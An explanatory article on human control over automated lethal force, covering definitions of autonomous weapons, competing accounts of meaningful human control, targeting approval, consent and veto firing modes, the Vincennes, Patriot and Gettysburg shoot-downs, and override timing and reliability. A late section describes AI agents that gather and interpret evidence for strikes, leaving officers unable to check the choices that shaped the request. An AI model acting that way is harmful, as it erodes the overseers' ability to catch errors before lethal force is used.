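# Human control over automated lethal force: overrides, delayed approvals and dual confirmation

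## What human control over lethal force means

Human control over lethal force consists of arrangements that put a human decision between a weapon finding a target and firing at it. It covers limits that commanders set before a mission, approvals to fire, supervision, and commands to stop. The subject became more important as software took over more of the work before a shot, such as searching for, recognising and tracking targets. Most governments accept that people must keep some control, but they have argued for more than a decade about what that control consists of.

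### A request to fire on four people

In a hypothetical case, an armed drone circles over a district with orders to look for one man, the commander of an enemy unit. Its software matches a figure on the road to the man's description and follows him for twenty minutes. He stops at a parked truck where three other people are waiting. The software then sends its operator a request to fire on all four.

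The British Ministry of Defence described a similar mission in a 2011 doctrine note. An uncrewed aircraft searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons, published an objection to this passage in its policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013).

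People can influence what the drone does at four points. Before take-off, commanders can limit where it flies, how long it searches, and how many people one request may cover. When the request arrives, someone can approve or refuse it. An operator can supervise the tracking and the attack, and may notice a child climbing down from the truck. The operator can also stop the attack with an override, a human command that halts or changes what the system is doing, if the command arrives in time and the weapon can still respond.

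Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that operators have in some ways the least control of anyone involved, because designers and commanders have already decided what the operator will see and what the weapon may do. Public debate still tends to focus on the operator. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, adds that commanders can control the weapon's surroundings, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians.

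A request to fire may pass through a computer before any officer sees it. A clearance server is the service, often remote, that passes on the request, checks authority and returns the answer. The name is descriptive, not a term of military doctrine.

Whoever answers the request has to apply three rules from the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and never to aim at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking who is present or waiting for a better moment. The operator therefore needs to know who the other three people are. They may be lawful targets themselves if they are fighters, but if they are civilians who stopped to help with a flat tyre, their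 likely deaths weigh against the value of killing the commander, and the operator should ask whether the commander will soon walk away from them. No formula determines when the harm becomes excessive. Article 36 argues that deciding this takes a moral judgment, which better software testing cannot supply.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once it is activated. This wording follows a US Defense Department directive, which Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe as the source of the most commonly cited definition. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets by itself but engages only those that a person has selected. The drone in the example is semi-autonomous as long as it waits for approval. If a technician changes one setting so that it fires without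 approval, it becomes an autonomous weapon system with no change to its hardware.

The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that many existing weapons fit more than one of the official US categories, depending on their mode. The US definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes systems that an operator can supervise and override, provided the systems can select and engage targets without further input.

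A second vocabulary describes where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, deciding and firing:

- With a human in the loop, nothing fires until a person acts.
- With a human on the loop, the system can fire by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- With a human out of the loop, the system selects and engages targets after activation with no human intervention.

Some weapons fall between these positions. WJLTA's *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021), an article from a law journal's blog, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which can circle for up to two and a half hours after launch. People set its objectives in advance, but much about the eventual strike is still undecided at launch.

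The definitions leave unclear what it means to "select" a target. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, asks whether it means choosing the target or merely detecting it. In the drone's case, the operator approves the strike, but the software drew up the list of four. Britain's 2011 definition was much stricter than the American one. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, it required a system able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which hardly any weapon would satisfy. Such differences help explain why experts disagree about whether autonomous weapons already exist. Hepworth and colleagues think it would be difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use. The international lawyer Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, reports that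 armed forces have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. He concedes that, for two drones used in Ukraine, outsiders cannot tell whether the crews switched that mode on.

A weapon's label also determines how much scrutiny it gets. Under the 2012 US directive, senior officials had to certify an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but Gubrud (2015) noted that semi-autonomous systems were exempt. Developers therefore had a reason to keep a nominal human approval in their designs. The argument over terms was still open as of July 2026, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

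### Escalation, and what happens when signals stop

Lethal escalation can mean three kinds of increase in force. A system can go from tracking a person to killing that person, or from one target to several. A state can also go from conventional to nuclear weapons, where a single mistaken escalation could kill more people than all drone strikes so far.

The drone's request takes two of these steps at once, from watching to killing and from one man to four, without a matching increase in evidence. After twenty minutes of tracking, the operator may have good grounds to believe that the man is the commander. But the people beside the truck came into view only at the end, so the tracking provides almost no evidence about them, and a single "yes" would still approve killing all four.

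Control also depends on what the weapon does when it receives no signal. In a fail-safe design, a fault or lost signal leaves the weapon in its less dangerous state, usually not firing. Railway air brakes work the same way. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. The opposite design, which strategists call fail-deadly, acts when signals stop. The standard example is a nuclear force with standing orders to retaliate if it loses contact with its headquarters. A drone that fires unless someone objects within thirty seconds is somewhat similar, because a jammed radio has the same effect as permission. Holding fire can sometimes be the more dangerous state, since a ship's crew may die if its defensive gun shuts down while a missile is approaching.

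### Three accounts of meaningful human control

Since 2013 most of this debate has used the phrase "meaningful human control", which means that people must have enough information, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. The organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase in April 2013. The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, and Article 36 replied that this promise was empty without some explanation of what control required. It pointed out that a human would set the mission's parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon. Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, soon used similar language. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported that he called for humans to keep "meaningful control over weapons of war".

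Article 36 set three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a given target, and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. By this test, the drone's request might count as one attack or as four, and the paper gives no rule for counting attacks.

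Two American defence analysts tried to turn the phrase into something that soldiers could use. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with what the word "meaningful" rules out. Imagine a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and a weapon that fires at each press. A human has fired the weapon, yet has no idea at what or why. They then looked at how armed forces already use weapons, and drew out three components:

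1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

The paper deliberately leaves out some things campaigners wanted. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means to suspend an attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre answered that nobody has had complete awareness of a target area since at least the catapult, and that a thrown rock cannot be called back. They count it as meaningful control when a fighter pilot fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range, though the pilot may have seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors.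 They say the same of the automatic defences against incoming missiles and rockets that at least 30 countries have, where people set the rules, switch the system on and supervise it without approving each shot.

This is a serious argument against any standard that would outlaw weapons in uncontroversial use. But if a missile that cannot be recalled is under effective control because its crew understood it before launch, then a stop command is a useful addition to control, not part of it. Hepworth and colleagues, however, draw on two earlier reviews to list four elements that definitions of meaningful human control usually share, and one is an effective means of intervention with enough time to use it. The difference matters more for a drone that searches for hours than for a missile that flies for seconds, because the scene has far more time to change.

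The third account comes from philosophy. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an act if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the weapon as part of that process and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

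Under the condition they call tracking, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. They borrow the test for facts from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If children were present at the target, the system would report them, and if none were present, it would not. Both must hold across a wide range of situations, including ones that never occurred in testing. A program that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows how a system can score well and still fail. It had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Targeting software that recognised fighters by their trucks would have the same defect, and could mistake a family in a borrowed truck for fighters. The system must also respond to its users' reasons. If the commander's reason for the mission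 justified killing only one man, a request to kill four is a sign that the software is not tracking that reason.

The other condition, tracing, requires that responsibility for what the system does can always be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who properly understands it. The model is the drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, having been capable when choosing to drink. If the drone's display hid that its identification was weak, responsibility might pass from the operator to the display's designers, or to a commander who knew of the flaw and used the system anyway. Users have a duty to check beforehand that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

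Under the philosophical account, the reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or legislators, so a weapon could in principle pass both tests while firing without human approval. Article 36, which requires a positive human action for every attack, would reject that weapon however well it discriminated between targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad ends.

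### The dispute over the phrase

These accounts differ widely, and many people find the phrase "meaningful human control" too vague to use. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warned that without a definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that speakers often don't specify whether they mean control over the weapon system, its critical functions or the individual attack. A decade later, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found that the concept still had no universally accepted definition and no place in existing humanitarian law.

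Some critics would replace the word "control". The US directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves more room for judgments people make before launching the weapon. The UN's expert group on these weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Hepworth and colleagues prefer "meaningful human command". Armies already let subordinates act on their own within a commander's stated intent, and they would extend this to machines. Their military case is strong. An enemy will jam the radio link that constant supervision needs, and a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. They also find it odd to buy autonomous systems and then forbid them to act autonomously. But delegation between soldiers rests on mutual trust, the one principle they mark as not applicable to machines in their own comparison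 of command principles. They mark commander's intent "Yes and No". A lieutenant who finds three strangers beside the target can work out what the colonel would have wanted, but whether software can do so is disputed.

Heller goes further and would drop real-time control altogether, because people who supervise weapons in combat are tired, hurried and prone to trust the machine too much, and no one could follow the choices of a whole swarm. Heller would replace it with "meaningful human certification", in which people decide calmly, before any fighting, which targets are lawful and whether the weapon can attack them at least as well as soldiers would. These decisions are surely better than rushed ones, but they are about kinds of target. Boulanin and colleagues say the core problem with autonomous weapons is that users don't know, when they activate one, the specific target, time or place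 of the force that follows. A certifying officer could not know who would be standing near a particular target either. A certificate could forbid strikes on groups, but that would also rule out some lawful attacks.

Defenders of meaningful control reply that the term can be vague in borderline cases and still identify clear failures. Article 36 (2015) said that control requires, at a minimum, more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". An operator who has four seconds and sees only a red box on a screen lacks the time and information to decide anything. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, shares that worry but thinks the usual phrase allows such failures, since an army can install a kill switch that nobody ever uses and call the result control. Holland Michel instead suggests "mindful" control, which requires an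 attentive user who, for example, must check other sources for civilians before the interface accepts an approval.

Even attentive control can end in a wrong decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all agreed on the target. Ramos authorised fire, which struck the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, and at once told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. The decision met most of the definitions' requirements: information from several sources, a deliberate human act and a person who answered for it. Heller could cite the same incident as evidence for certification, since an exhausted officer was deciding under the conditions that most distort judgment. Ramos accepts that software that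 flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, but still wants a human to make the decision to fire in close ground combat.

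## How a request to use lethal force is approved

Armed forces check a target in several steps before a weapon fires, and the final approval relies on those checks being sound. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's two versions of this process. Planners use deliberate targeting for targets they already know about. They research a candidate, check that it is a lawful target and that their orders allow an attack, estimate the civilian harm, and rank it against other targets on an approved list. When a target is identified too late for the full process, staff use dynamic targeting, which applies the same criteria faster and less formally.

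The drone's request to fire on four people would mix slow and fast approval. The enemy commander may have been on an approved list for weeks. Nobody had heard of the three people at the truck until a few minutes ago, so they would get the fast approval process, if anyone examined them separately at all.

### From detection to release

During detection, software groups related radar echoes or video frames into a track, a numbered object with a position, course and speed that a crew can follow. The software can miss an object, split one into two or merge two into one. For example, it might treat two people standing close together at the truck as one, and the request would then list three people instead of four.

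To identify the track, an operator or a program compares it with other evidence, such as its path, its radio emissions and intelligence reports. Aircraft also carry transponders that answer an electronic challenge with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The operator or program then assigns a label, such as "friend", "unknown", "assumed enemy" or a man's name. A wrong label is hard to correct because everyone who later handles the request starts from it. NATO doctrine therefore requires positive identification just before an attack, when the people about to fire must confirm that the person in view is the one on the list.

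The request is next checked against the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire. Software can check the parts that consist of lists and maps, such as a no-strike list or a boundary that the drone may not cross, and a clearance server could return those answers almost at once. Officers and legal advisers judge the rest, for example whether an approaching aircraft has shown hostile intent. They permit the attack, forbid it or refer it to a higher authority, as NATO requires for some sensitive targets. This check assumes that the target's label is correct, so if the man on the road is not the commander, the rules will still authorise killing a stranger even when they are applied correctly.

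Analysts then estimate civilian harm, usually with software, based on the weapon's effects, the surroundings and the people nearby. Some forces compare the result with a numerical threshold. The estimate leaves out anyone the sensors missed, such as a child asleep in the truck. As Sari notes, nobody can weigh civilian deaths against military advantage before establishing who is a lawful target. The same video of the truck could therefore support an estimate of no civilian deaths or of three, depending on who was judged a lawful target in the earlier steps.

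The person with authority, perhaps a ship's captain or a general, gets all this as a summary and can approve, refuse or wait. The summary usually leaves out whatever someone further down discarded, including doubts about the label. Asking a superior to agree adds little if the superior sees only the same summary.

Release carries out the approval by launching the weapon, often through several physical acts by different people. It can fail because the scene has changed since the approver last looked. It can also happen without approval of that particular target if the crew has set the weapon to fire by itself.

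### Consent, veto and the switch between them

Under approval by consent, the weapon fires only after a person says yes, whereas under approval by veto it fires unless a person says no in time. An attentive operator with enough time gets the same result either way. If the operator is distracted or confused, the weapon fires under veto but not under consent.

Many weapons can work either by consent or by veto. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy fact file *AEGIS Weapon System*. Operators control it partly through "doctrine statements", which the Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* describes as automatic actions for targets that meet set conditions. A hypothetical statement might cover anything that flies low and fast towards the ship without a friendly IFF reply. If the action is to alert an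 operator, the ship needs the crew's consent to fire, but if the action is to engage, the same radar and missiles are used without waiting for consent, unless the crew vetoes the launch.

The Navy's Ship Self-Defense System can likewise recommend an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons itself, according to another training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, also has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the operator can only step in to prevent one.

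Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that ships use as a last defence. Sari writes that it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the cycle. Crews can still keep it from firing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that on the day the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" on. Releasing that hold would have let the gun fire unless the crew vetoed it, instead of only with their consent.

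In a veto mode, a person has also approved the shot, but earlier and in general terms. The officer who activates a doctrine statement approves a shot at every object that meets its conditions while it is active. This works well if only enemy missiles can meet those conditions, as may be true in mid-ocean during a war, but it is much riskier beside a busy airport.

### Why crews use automatic modes

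The main military argument for automatic modes is lack of time. Because the earth curves, a radar 15 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until the missile is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds. At three times that speed it takes 28 seconds. In that time the ship has to identify the missile and launch an interceptor, and the interceptor has to reach it. If four of the faster missiles arrived together and an officer needed ten seconds to approve each shot, the officer would get to the fourth after 30 seconds, when it would already have hit. A gun that can hit targets at 1.5 kilometres has only five seconds to fire at one of the slower missiles.

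Admiral William Crowe, the senior US military officer in 1988, used the same reasoning when reviewing the Vincennes case. Iran could launch its Silkworm anti-ship missiles near the Strait of Hormuz at a few minutes' notice, and they would reach a ship within seconds. Crowe considered an Aegis cruiser the best available defence. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, American commanders received clearer authority to fire first. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, still describes automation that "minimizes operator dependency" as central to Aegis.

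This argument is hard to rebut for missile defence, because a missile could sink the ship while its captain is deciding whether to consent to a shot, and a missile carries no people. The argument is weaker for slower targets that may carry people. Iran Air 655, for example, was flying at about 380 knots, and the Vincennes tracked it for seven minutes.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The flight was 27 minutes late and carried about 290 people. The ship's radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy".

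About three minutes later, the identification supervisor reported an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators concluded that the code had not come from the airliner. The supervisor's equipment received replies from one area at a time, and this area did not move with the selected aircraft. For almost 90 seconds it had stayed over Bandar Abbas, where a parked military aircraft could have sent the reply. The computer recordings contained only the airliner's actual code, a type used by civilian aircraft. But a crew member had already tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen.

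The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so operators read it from small displays on their own consoles. The aircraft climbed throughout and was at nearly 13,000 feet when the first missile left the ship, but in the last minute a petty officer repeatedly called out that it was descending. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed these reports on without looking at the display in front of him, later explaining that he "had no reason to doubt them". A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who already believe in an attack unconsciously distort new information to fit it.

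The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers was focused mostly on the gunboats, and one of the ship's guns had jammed. The ship turned so sharply to bring the other gun into position that books and equipment fell off the desks.

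Rogers could still have refused. He had told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but when it reached that distance he waited, partly because it was emitting no radar signals. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. His superior had agreed to the shot on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but had no live data to check the identification. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members decided that it was a civilian flight. They said they had told the ship's tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it.

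The crew also treated the aircraft's silence as a sign of danger. The Vincennes broadcast its warnings on a military and a civilian distress frequency, but investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The crew's mistake was more likely because American ships in the region had challenged 150 contacts over the previous month, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. Yet in one week that July, more than 1,700 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the area.

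Firing required consent at more than one point. The captain had to turn a firing key, and the missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order before pressing a button marked "firing authorize". No one had to approve the F-14 label, which stayed on the screen unless someone got it removed. Crist noted that Rogers led his team by "command by negation", in which subordinates go ahead unless the captain objects, and that this made him depend even more on what they told him.

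Investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Crist thought that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this. He wrote that even without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe meant this as a defence of Rogers, but it also shows a weakness in the procedure. If crews treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile until they have proof that it is not, doubt makes them more likely to fire, much as silence leads to firing in a veto mode.

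The inquiry found no US personnel culpable. It recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft. Both changes would have helped the captain check his team's reports, though neither would have given him more time.

### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew got no IFF reply identifying it as friendly. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They could have held fire, and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft after a short delay. But the display showed a missile coming towards them, and their training had focused more on generic threats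 than on false alarms.

On 2 April, the Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and its interceptors killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters was still assessing the track when it ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers made it fire. The officers could have refused to ready them, but they did not realise that they were deciding whether to shoot.

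In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that IFF had worked poorly and that the batteries shared too little information with other units. It also found that operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The 60 or so batteries in the field may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each observation carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, two million observations would produce two shoot-downs on average.

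John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the human role in these accidents and summarised his findings in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Automation had left the crew supervising software that was usually right, a task people do poorly over long periods. Hawley argued that this takes more expertise than operating the system by hand, because the supervisor must recognise the rare cases when the software is wrong. But the Army had mostly given its crews routine drills. An operator who can veto a shot will rarely do so without an independent reason to doubt the display.

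### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets were returning after American strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, who had responded with drones and cruise missiles. Within about a minute, the Gettysburg fired at two jets. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18 after both crew members had ejected. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

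The cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), both jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and Gettysburg watchstanders believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The ship's IFF was also faulty, but the people on watch did not know it, so they took the lack of a friendly reply as information about the aircraft. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that its helicopter could land.

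The captain made the decision to fire, so this too was a failure of consent. The Navy withheld much of its report, and the public accounts omit how many seconds he had to decide. Investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). They concluded that it was wrong given all the information available, and that his team had been unable to restore his grasp of the situation.

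Other people could have objected but did not. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes, the Navy's phrase for speaking up when a superior seems to be wrong. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so its crew had little practice working with the group's people and aircraft. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Other calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored.

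The Vincennes and Gettysburg accidents have nearly opposite technical causes. On the Vincennes, Aegis held correct data about the airliner, but the crew replaced it with mistaken reports. On the Gettysburg, the equipment gave the crew a false picture and they relied on it too much. A rule that captains should trust the computer more might have saved the airliner, but would have made the Gettysburg accident more likely. Knowing where a label came from and whether its source was working would have helped each captain more. The Navy later found that the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers, and told The War Zone that it had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

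### When software prepares the case

In all these accidents, the software tracked objects already in front of the crew. Newer systems also help to decide whom to look for. Sari describes tools that find candidate targets, match them to profiles and rank them, including the American system Maven. Israel's Habsora reportedly combines phone, image and location data, and may check that a suspect phone is at a particular address before it issues an alert. Sari concludes that no existing system automates the whole selection process. Decision-support software, by definition, leaves at least one human decision between its output and a strike, but that decision may be reduced to confirming what the software proposes.

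AI agents could take over more of the preparation. An agent combines a language model with a memory and tools such as databases and sensor controls. It breaks a goal into smaller tasks, carries them out, checks the results and repeats this until it judges the goal complete. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, imagines a commander asking which of several trucks might be carrying a hostage. An agent could direct more sensors at the trucks, find that three cameras had recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and answer with a probability. If a radar put a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera put it at 38, the agent could infer that both readings came from the same vehicle. With older systems, engineers would have to program such goals and comparisons in advance.

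Davidovic argues that these strengths also weaken human control. The agent chooses what evidence to collect and interprets it, so by the time a request reaches an officer, the agent has made most of the choices that shape it. Davidovic concludes that language-model agents for data fusion and battle management cannot justifiably be used in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions, but considers a ban unrealistic.

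It is unclear how far this has gone. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system from the company Anduril, has such an agent at its core. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the Pentagon's innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

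One objection is that approvers have always depended on other people's interpretations. Crowe wrote that nobody can double-check every report in battle and that a captain has to rely on the team. On the Vincennes, a program that compared the spoken altitude reports with the recorded data could have warned the captain of the discrepancy. An agent might do this better than a tired crew. So relying on an agent is not inherently worse than relying on a petty officer, and which is worse depends partly on which makes more mistakes.

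It also depends on whether anyone else can catch those mistakes. Rogers's adviser could have corrected the altitude report by glancing at a display. When an agent has merged hundreds of sources, there may be no such simple check. The agent also chooses when to stop collecting evidence. If its confidence estimates fluctuate and it stops on reaching 90 per cent, it will sometimes stop when the estimate is too high by chance. The officer would see the 90 per cent but might not see the earlier, lower figures.

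Suppose an agent prepared the drone's request and reported "enemy commander with three fighters, 93 per cent confidence". The officer could still judge how much the commander's death would matter and whether the strike could wait, but could not tell whether the figure applied only to the commander or to all four people. To judge the attack, the officer would need separate evidence for each person, including any evidence that the label was wrong. The only evidence against the three others might be that they were standing beside the commander. The officer could then refuse the strike, or wait until the commander was alone.

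## Stopping an attack that has already begun

People can still intervene after an attack has been approved. For example, an operator might approve a strike on four people at a truck, one of whom is believed to be a commander. Someone may then notice a child climbing down from the cab, or learn that the man is not the commander. An override can help at that point only if some part of the attack can still be stopped.

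### What each command can stop

| Command | What it does | When it no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Keeps a weapon from firing | Once the weapon fires |
| Cease fire | Ends firing that is under way | For each shell or missile, once it has left the weapon |
| Divert or destroy | Steers a guided weapon away or blows it up in flight | Once it can't turn clear, or its debris would hit the same people |
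| Recall | Orders a drone to break off and return | Once it releases its weapon or, if the drone itself is the weapon, once it can't pull out of its dive |

US air-defence crews use "hold fire" more broadly, as an order that also covers destroying missiles already in flight.

Few weapons allow all of these commands. An unguided shell has no receiver, so nobody can stop it after it leaves the barrel, though a cease-fire can still prevent the next shell. If the drone has already released a missile, recalling the drone won't protect the people at the truck. The operator would have to redirect the missile itself to empty ground within its reach.

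### The time condition

A stop works only if the time people and equipment need is shorter than the time left:

time to notice + time to decide + time to send + time to act < time before impact

Suppose the missile is 25 seconds from the truck when the child appears. The operator takes 8 seconds to notice and 6 to decide, the command takes 2 seconds to reach the missile, and the missile takes 1 second to respond. The total is 17 seconds, which leaves 8 to spare. If a busy clearance server adds 10 seconds, the total rises to 27 and the override comes 2 seconds too late.

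The deadline for aborting a strike is often earlier than impact. If the missile needs its last five seconds to steer clear of everyone at the truck, the eight-second margin in the first case shrinks to three. If the operator's video is also two seconds old, one second remains.

Before a flight, engineers at missile test ranges have to add up the delays in stopping the vehicle. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which covers US test ranges, counts delays in tracking, displays and transmission as well as the safety officer's reaction time. Most ranges allow no more than a quarter of a second between the start of a stop command and its effect on the vehicle. Longer delays may restrict where the vehicle can fly.

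In the drone example, noticing and deciding take 14 of the 17 seconds, so a faster radio would help less than a display that drew the operator's eye to the child. Firing from farther away would give the operator more time, but more people could walk up to the truck before impact.

### Failures that nobody notices

An override may go unused for years, so it can fail without anyone noticing. If its receiver dies, or a software update leaves it unable to recognise the command, every mission looks normal until someone needs to stop an attack. Crews notice faults sooner in a radio they use every day, because nobody answers when they call.

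Safety engineers estimate this risk with a simple approximation:

average chance of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Just after a successful test, the chance that the override is broken is close to zero. It rises steadily until the next test, when it is about the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. An emergency could come at any point in that period, so the average chance matters, and it is about half the maximum. With 0.00001 failures an hour, or about one in eleven years of continuous operation, the average is about 4.4% with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly tests.

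The approximation holds when the failure rate is constant and the rate times the interval between tests is well below one. The exact figure for the yearly test is 4.3%, so the error is negligible. The error matters after ten years without a test, when the approximation gives 44% and the exact figure is 33%.

It also assumes that tests find every fault, that technicians repair faults at once, and that emergencies are no more likely when the equipment is broken. These assumptions are less likely to hold. Suppose a monthly test confirms that the console sends the command but not that the weapon obeys it, and so misses a tenth of all failures. Over ten years of service, the missed failures alone would add about 4.4 percentage points to the average, making monthly testing roughly as bad as thorough yearly testing. The third assumption may fail in war, because an enemy may be jamming radios during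 the attack that someone needs to stop.

### A separate channel

If the stop command uses the same radio, power supply and software as the command to fire, one fault can both cause a wrongful attack and prevent anyone from stopping it. A clearance server that freezes after approving a strike can't pass on a cancellation.

When a rocket or target drone veers off course on a test range, a safety officer can use its flight termination system to cut its thrust, break it up or leave it unable to keep flying. Under the Range Commanders Council standard, this system must work independently of the vehicle's other systems and have its own power. On some uncrewed aircraft, the ordinary control link may serve as a backup, but it cannot override the dedicated termination link. Range safety staff, not the team testing the vehicle, control the consoles.

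The system must also have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95% confidence. A single channel with the failure rate above would need a thorough test every 200 hours (about eight days) to keep its average chance of failure at 0.1%. Ranges instead use duplicate equipment and test the whole system before flight. The reliability figure is mostly a prediction from analysis and component tests, because demonstrating it by trials alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

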